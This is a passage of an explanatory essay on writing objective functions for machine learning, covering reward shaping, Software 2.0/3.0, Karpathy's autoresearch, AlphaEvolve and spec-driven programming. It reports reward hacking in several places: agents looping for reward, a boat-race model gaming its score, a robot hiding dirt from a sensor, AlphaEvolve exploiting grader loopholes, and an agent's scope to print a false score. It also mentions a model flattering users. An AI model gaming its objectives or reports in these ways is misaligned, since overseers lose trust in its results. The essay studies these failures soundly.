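# Writing objectives instead of code, and the state of engineering practice for safe reward specification

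## What it means to write an objective

To write an ordinary computer program, a person works out how to do a task and writes down the steps. To produce a program with machine learning, a person instead writes an objective function, a rule that assigns a number to a result. A training process then adjusts a mathematical model, now usually a neural network, to raise or lower that number. The clearest case is reinforcement learning, in which a system called an agent learns by acting and receiving scores under a rule that a person supplies. Devidze writes in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) that these agents "are not explicitly programmed to solve tasks".

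### One task, written both ways

A toy problem called a gridworld shows the difference. An agent stands in one cell of a grid and can move up, down, left or right. One cell is the goal, and there may be walls.

A programmer working with instructions might tell the agent to step right if the goal is to the right, step left if it is to the left, and move up or down once it is in the correct column. That works on an empty board. If a wall is in the way, the agent pushes against it forever, so the programmer adds a rule for walls, then one for dead ends, or replaces all the rules with a textbook route-finding algorithm. In either case, every move traces back to a line of code that someone wrote, so when the agent goes wrong, the programmer can look for the faulty line.

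A programmer who writes an objective specifies almost nothing about how the agent should move. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes such a grid with three entries: the state is the agent's cell, the actions are the four moves, and the reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. The total for an attempt is then minus the number of steps, so the shortest route has the highest total. At first the agent moves mostly at random and its total is very low. When it happens to reach the goal sooner, the learning algorithm makes the moves from that attempt a little more likely. After enough attempts, the agent takes a direct route. The programmer doesn't have to write a separate rule for walls, because bumping into one wastes a step and so lowers the total.

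Knox gives two alternatives to the reward of −1 per step that seem just as sensible but are worse. The first gives +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. An agent can then collect unlimited reward by repeatedly stepping away and coming back, as long as it never reaches the goal. The second gives 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. It works only while the designer is right about which moves lead to the goal, and it fails if the goal's location changes. Knox's advice is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". The reward of −1 per step does this, whereas both alternatives score the method of reaching the goal.

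### Loss, reward, policy and return

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, treat "loss function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent terms for an objective function that differ mainly in direction. Training lowers the value of a loss function, which typically measures error, and raises the value of a reward function. For a system that picks out traffic lights in a picture puzzle, the loss might reflect the share of tiles it gets wrong. Reward functions are more usual in reinforcement learning, where the system receives a reward at each step or at the end of an attempt.

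The policy, the rule by which the trained system chooses its actions, is the program that the search finds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off and receives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Training begins with the heater switching on and off at random and might end with the policy "on below 70, otherwise off". Any programmer could have written that rule directly, but here the search produced it from the reward that a person wrote.

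Training does not raise single rewards. It raises the return, the sum of rewards over an attempt (or, where chance plays a part, the average return). Designers often count later rewards for less. They pick a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ to the power k:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end, and it favours getting rewards sooner. It also changes which behaviour is best. Given a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later, the best policy takes the 1 if γ is below 0.5 and waits if γ is above it. Knox calculates the effect of common values on a self-driving car that acts ten times a second. At γ = 0.9, a reward 2.2 seconds away counts for a tenth of its full value; at γ = 0.99, a reward has to be about 23 seconds away to be discounted that much.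 So a designer who picks 0.9 out of habit has written an objective in which a crash ten seconds from now hardly matters.

### Graders and training environments

By "AI", most people now mean language models, which produce text piece by piece. Developers first train them to predict text, then train many of them further by reinforcement learning. Lambert lists how this differs from textbook reinforcement learning. The policy starts as an already capable model, whereas the thermostat started from nothing. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the response usually gets one score with no discounting. Tasks that run over many turns are more like the grid example.

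The score can come from a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer, or from a check. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the check as a drop-in replacement for the reward model. The check returns 1 if the answer matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise, or, for code, the result of running unit tests, short programs that test whether other code behaves as it should.

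Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use such training material. They describe a task as a prompt and a grader, the program or model that scores an attempt. The task's environment determines what the model can do, such as run code or click through a copy of a website. People in the field use these terms inconsistently; here "training environment" means the task, allowed actions and grader together. A typical training environment holds a software project with a known bug. The prompt asks for a fix, the model edits files and runs commands, and the grader runs the project's tests. The model makes several attempts, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make what it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score, so developers look for tasks that it solves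 some of the time.

Writing an objective for a language model often means writing a grader, which is frequently a good deal of ordinary code. The phrase "objectives instead of code" is therefore a little misleading, because the programmer still writes code to evaluate the result.

### A bad objective, with numbers

In the grid example, suppose a designer makes the goal worth 10, leaves everything else at 0 and sets γ to 0.9. On a large grid, an agent that moves at random may take a very long time to reach the goal, and until it does, it has no score to learn from. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. So the designer makes a tile on the way to the goal worth 2 each time the agent steps on it.

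Now put the agent five steps from the goal, where it can collect the tile at once and then again every second step by moving off and back on. The two plans compare like this:

- Walk to the goal: 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9
- Stay with the tile: 2 + 2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.9⁴ + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 10.5

The best policy steps on and off the tile forever. Taking the reward of 2 once and then leaving is no better, because two steps later the agent faces the same choice with the same values. The learning algorithm is not faulty, and a stronger one would only find the loop sooner.

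Tuning the numbers helps only a little. If the designer raises the goal to 18, walking there is worth 10.6, slightly more than the tile, but from six steps away it is worth 9.6, which is less than the tile. With the original rewards, no discount factor makes the goal worth more than the tile, because that would require 10γ⁵(1 − γ²) to be greater than 2, and its maximum is about 1.23.

Changing the form of the bonus can stop an agent from collecting it repeatedly instead of pursuing the goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to keep touching it without trying to win. The survey then describes a solution that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved correct in 1999. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′)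 − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. The agent loses by stepping back roughly what it gained by stepping closer, so going in circles earns almost nothing, and the best policy is the same as it would be without the bonus. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates that in a navigation grid with a distance bonus that lacks this form, moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells is worth about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal.

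### Proxies and specification gaming

The tile is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. The designer wanted the agent to reach the goal, but the tile measured whether it was on its way. Rudner and Toner distinguish three things that would match in a good design: what the designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer wrote (the design specification), and what the system does when it runs (the revealed specification). On the grid, the ideal specification is reaching the goal, the design specification is the rewards of 10 and 2, and the revealed specification is endless hopping.

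Specification gaming means scoring well on the written objective without doing what its author intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. An agent that merely gets lost does not score highly, so its failure is an ordinary one. The first condition is harder to apply because the intention appears nowhere in the objective. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe an agent that earns points for every tomato plant that looks watered and can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. They ask how the agent could distinguish this from an ingenious solution such as turning on a sprinkler.

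"Reward hacking" is the more common name in recent papers. Some authors use it only for what happens during training, while others, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note, apply it to any exploitation of a score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which hacking occurs when optimising a proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. In the paper, a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This condition is extremely demanding. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, it holds only when one of the two rewards is constant.

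Published experiments have produced behaviour much like the hopping agent's. Leike and colleagues built a small boat race in which the agent receives 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth on one arrow earns as much as sailing round the track, so the researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that counts real progress. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the race. Two mid-sized models trained on the visible reward settled into the back-and-forth loop, with a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. A much larger model, neither trained on the race nor told its purpose, sailed proper laps and scored 24 visible and 48 hidden. Because the visible reward is nearly the same for both behaviours, it allows gaming without forcing it, and much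 depends on which behaviour the search happens to find first.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) deliberately gave a cleaning robot a reward that didn't match its task. The robot was supposed to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward counted the cells that a cheap sensor did not read as dirty, and it could hide dirt from the sensor with a rug. After training on this reward, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 by covering two cells and delivering nothing. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for still holding dirt at the end, and trained a new robot with some demonstrations of honest cleaning mixed in. The new robot didn't use the rug and delivered two of the four pieces. This was an improvement, but only on a single fixed layout, and Osei could penalize both tricks because Osei had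 designed the grid and knew them. Someone writing an objective for a messier task usually doesn't have a list of the possible tricks.

This raises two questions, and the first is what programmers will write in future. Andrej Karpathy, Peter Norvig and some other computer scientists have predicted a move from instructions towards objectives, though others expect something else. The second is how well people can write an objective today, and whether they can find errors like the tile worth 2 before the agent does. Knox, who teaches methods for catching such errors, opens the part of the lecture on designing rewards with "There are no best practices! (Well, not yet.)", and the people Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to gaming as the most important quality of a training environment. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because programmers could switch to writing objectives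 for their useful results well before anyone has a dependable way to check the objectives.

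## The view that programmers will write objectives

People have long expected that programmers would one day state goals and leave the procedure to the machine. Giacaglia (2022), in *Software 2.0*, quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who thought future computer languages would be "more concerned with goals and less with procedures specified by the programmer". Neural networks later made this practical, at least for some tasks.

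### Software 2.0

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, gave the idea its best-known name in a 2017 essay, "Software 2.0". He uses "Software 1.0" for explicit instructions that people write and "Software 2.0" for code produced by an optimisation process, usually as a neural network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine what it does. According to the lecture notes in Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)*, the search for such code is feasible because the programmer confines it to a continuous part of the space of possible programs. Training can then use calculus to find which small change to each weight would improve the program's score, and it repeats this step a great many times.

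Karpathy's early account of this work was mostly about data. Developers spend less time designing algorithms and more on "curating large, varied, and clean datasets", according to the talk abstract in Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*. For a system that classifies pictures, this is largely the same job as writing the objective, because the objective is to get as many labels right as possible and someone has to decide which labels are right. A team that relabels a thousand photographs of half-hidden stop signs has changed the objective, even though the formula is the same.

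By November 2025 the emphasis had moved to scoring. Karpathy argued in *Verifiability* that hand-written software "easily automates what you can specify", while trained software "easily automates what you can verify". On this view, anyone forecasting in the 1980s which jobs computers would take over should have asked whether a person could write down the steps, as they could for typing and bookkeeping. For trained systems, the better question is whether a machine can practise the task. That requires an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score any attempt.

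Bug fixing shows why this could matter. Nobody can write down the steps for repairing an arbitrary fault in an arbitrary program, so Software 1.0 could not automate the task. But the program's tests can score any attempted repair, and those scores are enough to train a model. Karpathy uses the same contrast to explain why language models improve quickly at mathematics and code, possibly past the best experts, but lag at creative and strategic work.

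The three conditions for a verifiable task determine whether a search can raise a score, but not whether the score is a good one. The grid with the tile worth 2 meets all three, and the agent still hops forever. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include the "amount of time spent watching videos", alongside mathematics and code. A company can count that time to the second and train a system to increase it without knowing whether the viewers are better off.

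Boykis (2017), an early critic, pointed to a caveat in Karpathy's essay that neural networks can "silently fail", for instance by picking up biases from their training data. Boykis argued that the best way to understand software is to know how someone wrote it and to have the source code, neither of which is available for a file of several million weights.

### What a user should have to say

In his 2019 talk *The Practice of Machine Learning*, Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook and for many years a research director at Google, considered the subject from the user's point of view. He called the traditional programmer a "micromanager". One of his examples is Makoto Koike, who built a machine that sorts cucumbers into nine classes. According to Norvig, Koike shouldn't have to say that the network needs 17 convolution layers, what the learning rate is, or that training should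 use "L2 loss" (the sum of squared errors). He should talk about cucumbers instead. He can supply samples of every class, warn that both daylight and lamplight fall on the sorting station, and explain that prickles and scratches matter less than other features. He should also say that the worst mistake is to put a class C cucumber in any other class.

Norvig's case for writing objectives lists the loss among the things the user shouldn't have to mention, which is odd because a loss is an objective function. He wants the user to state which mistakes are worst and somebody or something else to turn that into mathematics. That translation involves choices the user never made. Suppose the user says that misfiling a C is the worst mistake, and an engineer gives it a loss of 5 and any other mistake a loss of 1. If the sorter assigns a cucumber probability p of being a C and 1 − p of being a B,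 calling it a B has an expected loss of 5p and calling it a C has an expected loss of 1 − p. The sorter will therefore call it a C whenever p is above 1/6. A loss of 20 for misfiling a C would fit the user's statement equally well, but it would lower the threshold to 1/21, and more Bs would end up in the C bin.

Norvig is frank about this. The talk lists "utility function design" among the difficulties of machine learning and sets out what it calls the fundamental formula of AI:

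best action = the action a that maximises E[Utility(Result(a, s))]

Here s is the current state of the world, Result(a, s) is the result of taking action a in that state, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. Norvig matches most of the parts to technical subjects: estimating the state, modelling the world, reasoning about probability, and searching over actions. But he labels utility "Our Values/Desires", and a slide soon afterwards reads "What should I want?" According to the Foresight Institute's summary of another talk, Norvig said that the difficult part of AI is deciding what to optimise, not the algorithms.

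The 2019 talk also lists "bug fixes" for King Midas and other characters whose wishes came true too literally, including an undo function, simulations before small real tests, adversarial testing, monitoring and a way to shut the system down. These are sensible engineering measures, but most of them catch a wrong objective or limit its damage rather than help anyone write a right one. Norvig ends by asking what programmers will become. He considers teacher, general and philosopher, and settles on scientist. On this view, the makers of trained software have to study it by experiment.

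Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher at Brown University, treats rewards as one of several ways to tell a machine what to do. Ordinary programming is another, but it requires people to write rules, which a reward function does not. In a seminar talk, Littman said that most people program badly. Non-programmers asked to write simple if-then rules had trouble telling "if the dog goes outside while it is raining" from "if it starts raining while the dog is outside".

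People are bad at designing rewards too. In a study that Littman described, participants taught a virtual dog to walk along a path to a door without stepping on flowers. Most of them rewarded the dog for walking on the path and for reaching the door, and penalised it for stepping on the flowers. The dog then earns the most reward by pacing up and down the path forever, which is the tile problem again. A small penalty for each step on the path would have fixed this. Littman also pointed out that people sometimes already know the rule they want followed. A designer who only penalises crashes has to hope that a car works out what a red light means, when the designer could have written "if the light is red, stop".

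### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a small system in which a person fixes the score and a machine writes the code. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands, tries to improve the program that trains another, much smaller language model. adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes three files:

- *prepare.py*, which a person writes and the agent may not touch. It prepares the data and contains the evaluation.
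- *train.py*, which the agent edits. It contains the small model and the code that trains it.
- *program.md*, in which a person describes in ordinary English what to explore.

The agent changes *train.py*, trains the small model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version. Then it tries something else, running about twelve experiments an hour.

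The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the small model needs to encode each byte of text it didn't train on. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits. Counting per byte makes the score independent of the model's vocabulary, and Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* notes that this makes comparisons between different designs fair. The fixed training time prevents the agent from improving the score just by training for longer.

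The scoring is not fully separate from the code the agent can edit. According to charleslow, who published notes on the code, *prepare.py* sets the time limit, but *train.py* contains the training loop that enforces it and the line that calls the evaluation and prints the result. In principle, an agent could ignore the limit or print a false number. Karpathy's written instructions forbid some actions, which is a weaker protection than making them impossible.

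Karpathy let the agent run for two days. It carried out about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. Applied together to a larger model, the changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle* reports that the changes came from a 12-layer model and that the larger one had 24 layers. Karpathy had thought the project was already well tuned by hand. In one overnight session, the agent found that a group of weights lacked the usual penalty against growing too large, an omission that, according to adlrocha, the code's maintainers had missed for months.

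Karpathy concluded that a swarm of agents could work on "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he said researchers should take themselves out of the loop, at least where objective metrics exist. Some critics replied that this was AutoML, a family of methods for automatic tuning that companies had used for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker because they couldn't write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments. The dispute hardly affects the prediction that programmers will write objectives, because if companies had long been writing the metric and automating the rest, the prediction had started to come true earlier.

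A more serious objection is that the agent tests hundreds of changes against the same validation text, so some will score well by luck or because they happen to suit that text. If all 700 changes were useless and scores varied at random from run to run, a rule that keeps every new record would still keep about six of them (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1). Twenty is well above six, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, though it could explain part of it. adlrocha reports that some gains from one session did not reappear in the next, and that Karpathy called them "fragile" and acknowledged the risk of fitting the validation set.

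The larger model's results are some evidence that the agent learned more than the quirks of one text, since training still got faster with a different model and a different target. But the 11% improvement combines the effects of all 20 changes, so it doesn't show how many of them were real improvements, which a held-out test of each change would show.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind had built a more elaborate system of this sort a year earlier. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) labels the two halves of its diagram "Human defines 'What?'" and "AlphaEvolve figures out 'How?'" The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes a function called *evaluate*, which takes a candidate solution and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. When the task is to find large graphs with some property, *evaluate*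 runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size.

AlphaEvolve then picks an earlier program from a database, shows it to a language model together with other past attempts and their scores, and asks for an improvement. It runs *evaluate* on the result, stores the new program with its score, and repeats. Autoresearch follows a single line of improvements, but AlphaEvolve keeps a varied population of programs, so one that isn't currently the best can still lead to a new best program.

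One of AlphaEvolve's early tasks was to assign work to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, and the aim was to waste less capacity this way. The objective was performance in a simulator fed with past workloads. AlphaEvolve produced a formula a few lines long, which engineers checked on recent workloads that the search had not seen. After they deployed it everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also sped up an operation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%, and found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969.

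In the two Google projects, the engineers mostly did not rely on the objective to keep the system correct. The scheduling formula only ranks machines that the existing scheduler has found able to run the job, so a bad formula wastes capacity but can't put a job where it doesn't fit. In the training project, the search could change how the computer divides a calculation into pieces, but not the calculation itself. Since the search could not trade correctness for speed, the objective could simply be speed.

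AlphaEvolve is also a partial answer to Boykis, because it produces ordinary code. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to deep reinforcement learning for the scheduling problem partly because engineers could read and debug the result. If people write objectives in the future, they could still be able to read the programs.

AlphaEvolve has since been used on a wide range of problems. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%, and it raised the share of cases in which a model found a workable solution to a power-grid problem from 14% to over 88%. The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4%. Google made the system generally available in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's original announcement (2025). Google provides the language models, the database and the component that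 writes the prompts, and the customer supplies the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. This arrangement is about as close as a commercial product has come to Karpathy's picture. The search software is also becoming easier to get elsewhere. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

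Terence Tao and three colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported both successes and failures in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). Preparing a problem, which is the customer's half of the work, took up to a few hours on average. In most cases AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution, and in several it improved on it. But the choice of grader was critical, and the most direct statement of a goal can be a poor objective to search with. For example, one problem asks for cylinders that all touch one another, and the obvious score is the number that touch. A score based on the distances between them worked better and faster because it gave credit for near misses.

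Georgiev and colleagues also encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the grader. A typical loophole arose when the grader checked only a limited number of points for a condition that had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must stay positive and the grader checks a thousand points, the search may find a function that dips below zero between them. Few settings are likely to be more favourable for writing objectives, since these were expert mathematicians working on problems with exact definitions.

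*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent "many months" discovering the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. This is compatible with a few hours of preparation if the first version of an objective is quick to write and the revisions take most of the time. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends scores of −10,000 or worse for programs that break the rules, as a defence against reward hacking. It also recommends validation on fresh data for some uses, and partial credit, so that a program passing four tests out of five scores 0.8. Partial credit helps the search, but it also lets an incorrect program score well, so the customer still has to make sure that the final program passes all five tests.

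### Tasks without a score

None of these people claims that every task has a usable objective. Karpathy writes in the 2025 post that ability at work a machine can't verify "has to fall out from neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed", or come from weaker methods such as imitation. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. This rules out tasks that require experiments by hand, including much of natural science. They do let a language model grade qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as a program's simplicity, but they had not optimised the system for this.

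These concessions narrow the prediction considerably. It is strongest for work such as speeding up code, where a good measure already exists and engineers can block changes to whatever must stay the same. adlrocha, who is enthusiastic about autoresearch, asks what the equivalent of bits per byte would be for a new drug, or for a hypothesis that takes ten years to test. Even in autoresearch, Karpathy didn't convey everything he wanted through the metric. He used English in *program.md* to explain which directions he thought were worth exploring.

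## The view that programmers will write plain-language instructions

The English text in autoresearch's *program.md* fits a rival forecast, that people will describe what they want in ordinary language and a language model will carry it out, usually by writing conventional code. Karpathy is the best-known advocate of this forecast too.

### Software 3.0

Karpathy (2025), in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, added a third kind of software to the two in the 2017 essay. One of his examples is a program that classifies text as positive or negative. In Software 1.0, a programmer writes rules, perhaps ones that count words like "excellent" and "awful". In Software 2.0, the programmer collects labelled texts and trains a neural network on them. In Software 3.0, the programmer writes a request in English, perhaps with a few sample texts and answers, and gives it to a language model that someone else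 has already trained. In a 2026 talk that *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises, he described the model as an interpreter, software that directly carries out another program's instructions, where the program is whatever text the model is given.

The name covers two practices. In the example above, the model runs every time a new text arrives, and there is no conventional code to inspect. In what Karpathy called "vibe coding", a person describes an app, the model writes the code, and from then on the computer runs that code. Karpathy made a simple iPhone app this way without knowing Swift, the language it was written in. Forecasts about the future of programming are mostly about the second practice.

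Karpathy was fairly cautious about this view in the talk. His demo of MenuGen, an app that makes pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu, was working on his laptop within hours. Adding logins, payments and a web address took another week, mostly spent clicking through other companies' settings pages. He also advised programmers to ask for small changes, because a person still has to check a thousand new lines of code even if they appear instantly. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) quotes a slide, "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()", which means that a product has to work every time, while a demo only has to work once.

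### Specifications as the new code

Sean Grove (2025), then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made a stronger claim in *The New Code*, a conference talk the same year. He estimated that code accounts for only 10–20% of an engineer's value and that the rest is communication: finding out what users need, agreeing on goals, planning, and checking that the result helped. Yet people who program by prompting keep the generated code and throw away the prompt. Grove compared this to shredding a program's source code and carefully storing the file compiled from it. He would keep a written specification as the source and generate everything else from it, in whichever programming language is needed.

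The comparison with a compiler is limited because models are less predictable. A programming language's definition fixes what each line means, so recompiling a program should not change what it does. A model that builds the same specification twice can produce two programs that differ wherever the specification leaves something open, and users may have come to depend on one of those choices. Grove is right that code does not preserve the reasons behind it, but a specification also omits many decisions that are recorded only in the code.

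His main example is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company's models should behave. Each clause has an identifier and a matching file of difficult prompts for testing whether a model follows it. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users to an absurd degree. The Model Spec hadn't prevented the release, but it already had a section against flattery, so people could call the behaviour a bug, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

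Grove also explained how OpenAI can train a model on such a document. The model answers a difficult prompt, a second model scores the answer against the specification, and training reinforces high-scoring behaviour. According to the transcript in Coconote's *Importance of Specifications in AI Development*, he said the document becomes "both training material and eval material". The specification, which people write in prose, is then part of an objective function, because the second model uses it to give each answer a numerical score.

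### Language in place of numerical rewards

*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning systems in which several agents learn at once. Rewards are especially hard to write for these systems. If two robots lift a tabletop together, the designer has to decide how to divide the credit, and a reward that works today may fail once the robots change their behaviour. The paper argues that writing such rewards by hand "is becoming obsolete". A person would instead write an instruction such as "the robots should work together efficiently without collisions", and a language model would turn it into a reward function, look at how the trained agents behave, and revise the function.

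The method changes who writes the reward function, but the agents still train on numbers. A language model could add a tile worth 2 just as a human designer could, though it may well write better rewards on average. Su and colleagues cite Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions for 29 simulated robot tasks and beat human experts on 83% of them. But they acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents "remain limited", and they had not run the five experiments their paper proposes. They also cite reinforcement learning with automatic checks, the method behind the DeepSeek-R1 model, as evidence that language-based training is now mainstream. This is weak evidence, because the reward in that method is a number that a checking procedure computes.

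Su and colleagues acknowledge that language is ambiguous. "Agents should cooperate" could mean that they should share resources, keep out of each other's way or actively help, and different models might write quite different rewards from it. One of the proposed experiments would ask each of 60 people to predict what agents will do, both from about 20 lines of reward code and from a two-sentence description. The researchers expect the description to work better. It may be easier to understand, but the agents train on the code, so someone who reads only the description can't notice a mistake in how it was translated into code.

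### What programmers do now

At some companies, daily work has already changed. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work. Katelyn Lesse, who runs a platform engineering team of about 200 people at Anthropic, said Claude writes all of the team's code (杨, *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码*, 2026). Her engineers design the systems and the checks. When the team moved a large body of code from Python to Rust, people designed the procedure for checking the result, and agents did most of the rest.

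Reviewing this much code is hard. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude also writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The team behind the tool says nobody has a complete mental model of the program any more. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

Anthropic sells the tool and its staff are unusually good at using it, so other companies are probably behind. The figures also measure who produced the code, not how engineers spend their time. Still, they fit the plain-language forecast better than Karpathy's original one, because Claude produces ordinary code. The team that left Python, for example, ended up with a Rust program rather than a neural network that does the same job.

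Trencseni, a data science manager, made this point in *Karpathy* (2025), his response to the Software 3.0 talk, when AI wrote a smaller share of code. The Linux kernel, the Chrome browser and most large video games still run on conventional code, and neural networks have taken over only in areas such as speech recognition and self-driving. Trencseni thinks the main reason is that most companies don't have enough data to train a large network for their own problem. He suggests the name "Software 1.5" for what has spread instead, conventional code written with a model's help. Karpathy said in an online discussion of the talk that his version numbers are categories that will coexist, not a ranking.

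### Is a precise description already a program?

The classic objection comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In the late 1970s, he argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that moving work from a person to a machine doesn't necessarily save the person any. They also have to communicate, and a looser way of communicating can create more work for both. Formal notation is useful because a few simple rules exclude most kinds of nonsense, while ordinary language makes it easy to write statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". Dijkstra suspected that machines programmable in English would be as hard to build as to use. People have since built such machines, so only the objection about using them remains.

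Gabriella Gonzalez, a Haskell programmer, restated this argument in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all. Gonzalez examined the specification for Symphony, an OpenAI program that coordinates coding agents. OpenAI had said that a model could build Symphony from this document alone. Much of the document looks like code. It lists database fields with their types, and it gives the delay before retrying a failed job as the smaller of 10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1) milliseconds and a limit, normally five minutes. The delay is therefore 10 seconds after the first failure, 20 after the second, and five minutes from the sixth onward. Vaguer wording would not reliably produce the same delays.

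Gonzalez then asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell from the specification. The result had several bugs, and even after repairs it made no progress on a test job that asked it to create a blank repository. The specification was a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program, a big saving if it were sufficient. One failed attempt in a less common language doesn't show that specifications are never sufficient, particularly since coding models have improved since March 2026. But Gonzalez also gives an example that doesn't depend on the model. The data format YAML has a very detailed specification and a public set of tests, and most programs that read it still don't fully conform.

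Some experienced programmers have changed their minds about whether programmers will write plain-language instructions instead of code. Conffab's *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (2026) is by a software engineer with decades of experience who had seen several attempts to do without programmers fail. Until late 2025, the engineer therefore largely accepted the joke that a precise enough specification is called "code".

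Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the best reply to Dijkstra. In *On the success of 'natural language programming'* (2025), he points out that almost all programs already start as natural language, because customers and managers describe what they want in words. The words are vague, but programmers know the context and ask questions. If a customer wants the "daily average", a programmer asks whether this is the mean or the median. For orders of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 960 dollars, the mean is 200 and the median is 10. Brooker thinks critics wrongly picture a single step from a messy request to a perfect program, and count every further exchange as a failure. In *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* (2026), he likewise rejects the comparison of spec-driven development with "waterfall" projects, in which a team finishes the specification before anyone starts coding.

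This is convincing for most software, where someone soon notices a wrong answer and asks for a correction. Brooker concedes that sometimes nobody notices. One of his examples is Paxos, a method for getting several computers to agree on a value even if some fail. Its inventor's prose description led many programmers to make the same mistake, because a sentence in it can be read in two ways. Brooker would go back to formal languages for cases like this. He and Dijkstra therefore disagree mostly about how much software needs such precision.

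### One request, turned into tests

Suppose a user asks a model to "write a function that sorts a list of whole numbers". The user won't read the code, so they rely on tests to decide whether to accept it. *The Specification Spectrum* gives two possible tests: [1, 3, 2] must become [1, 2, 3], and [1, 0, −5] must become [−5, 0, 1]. The newsletter Computer Things argues that even one such test is a specification, since anyone can check a program against it, but an insufficient one.

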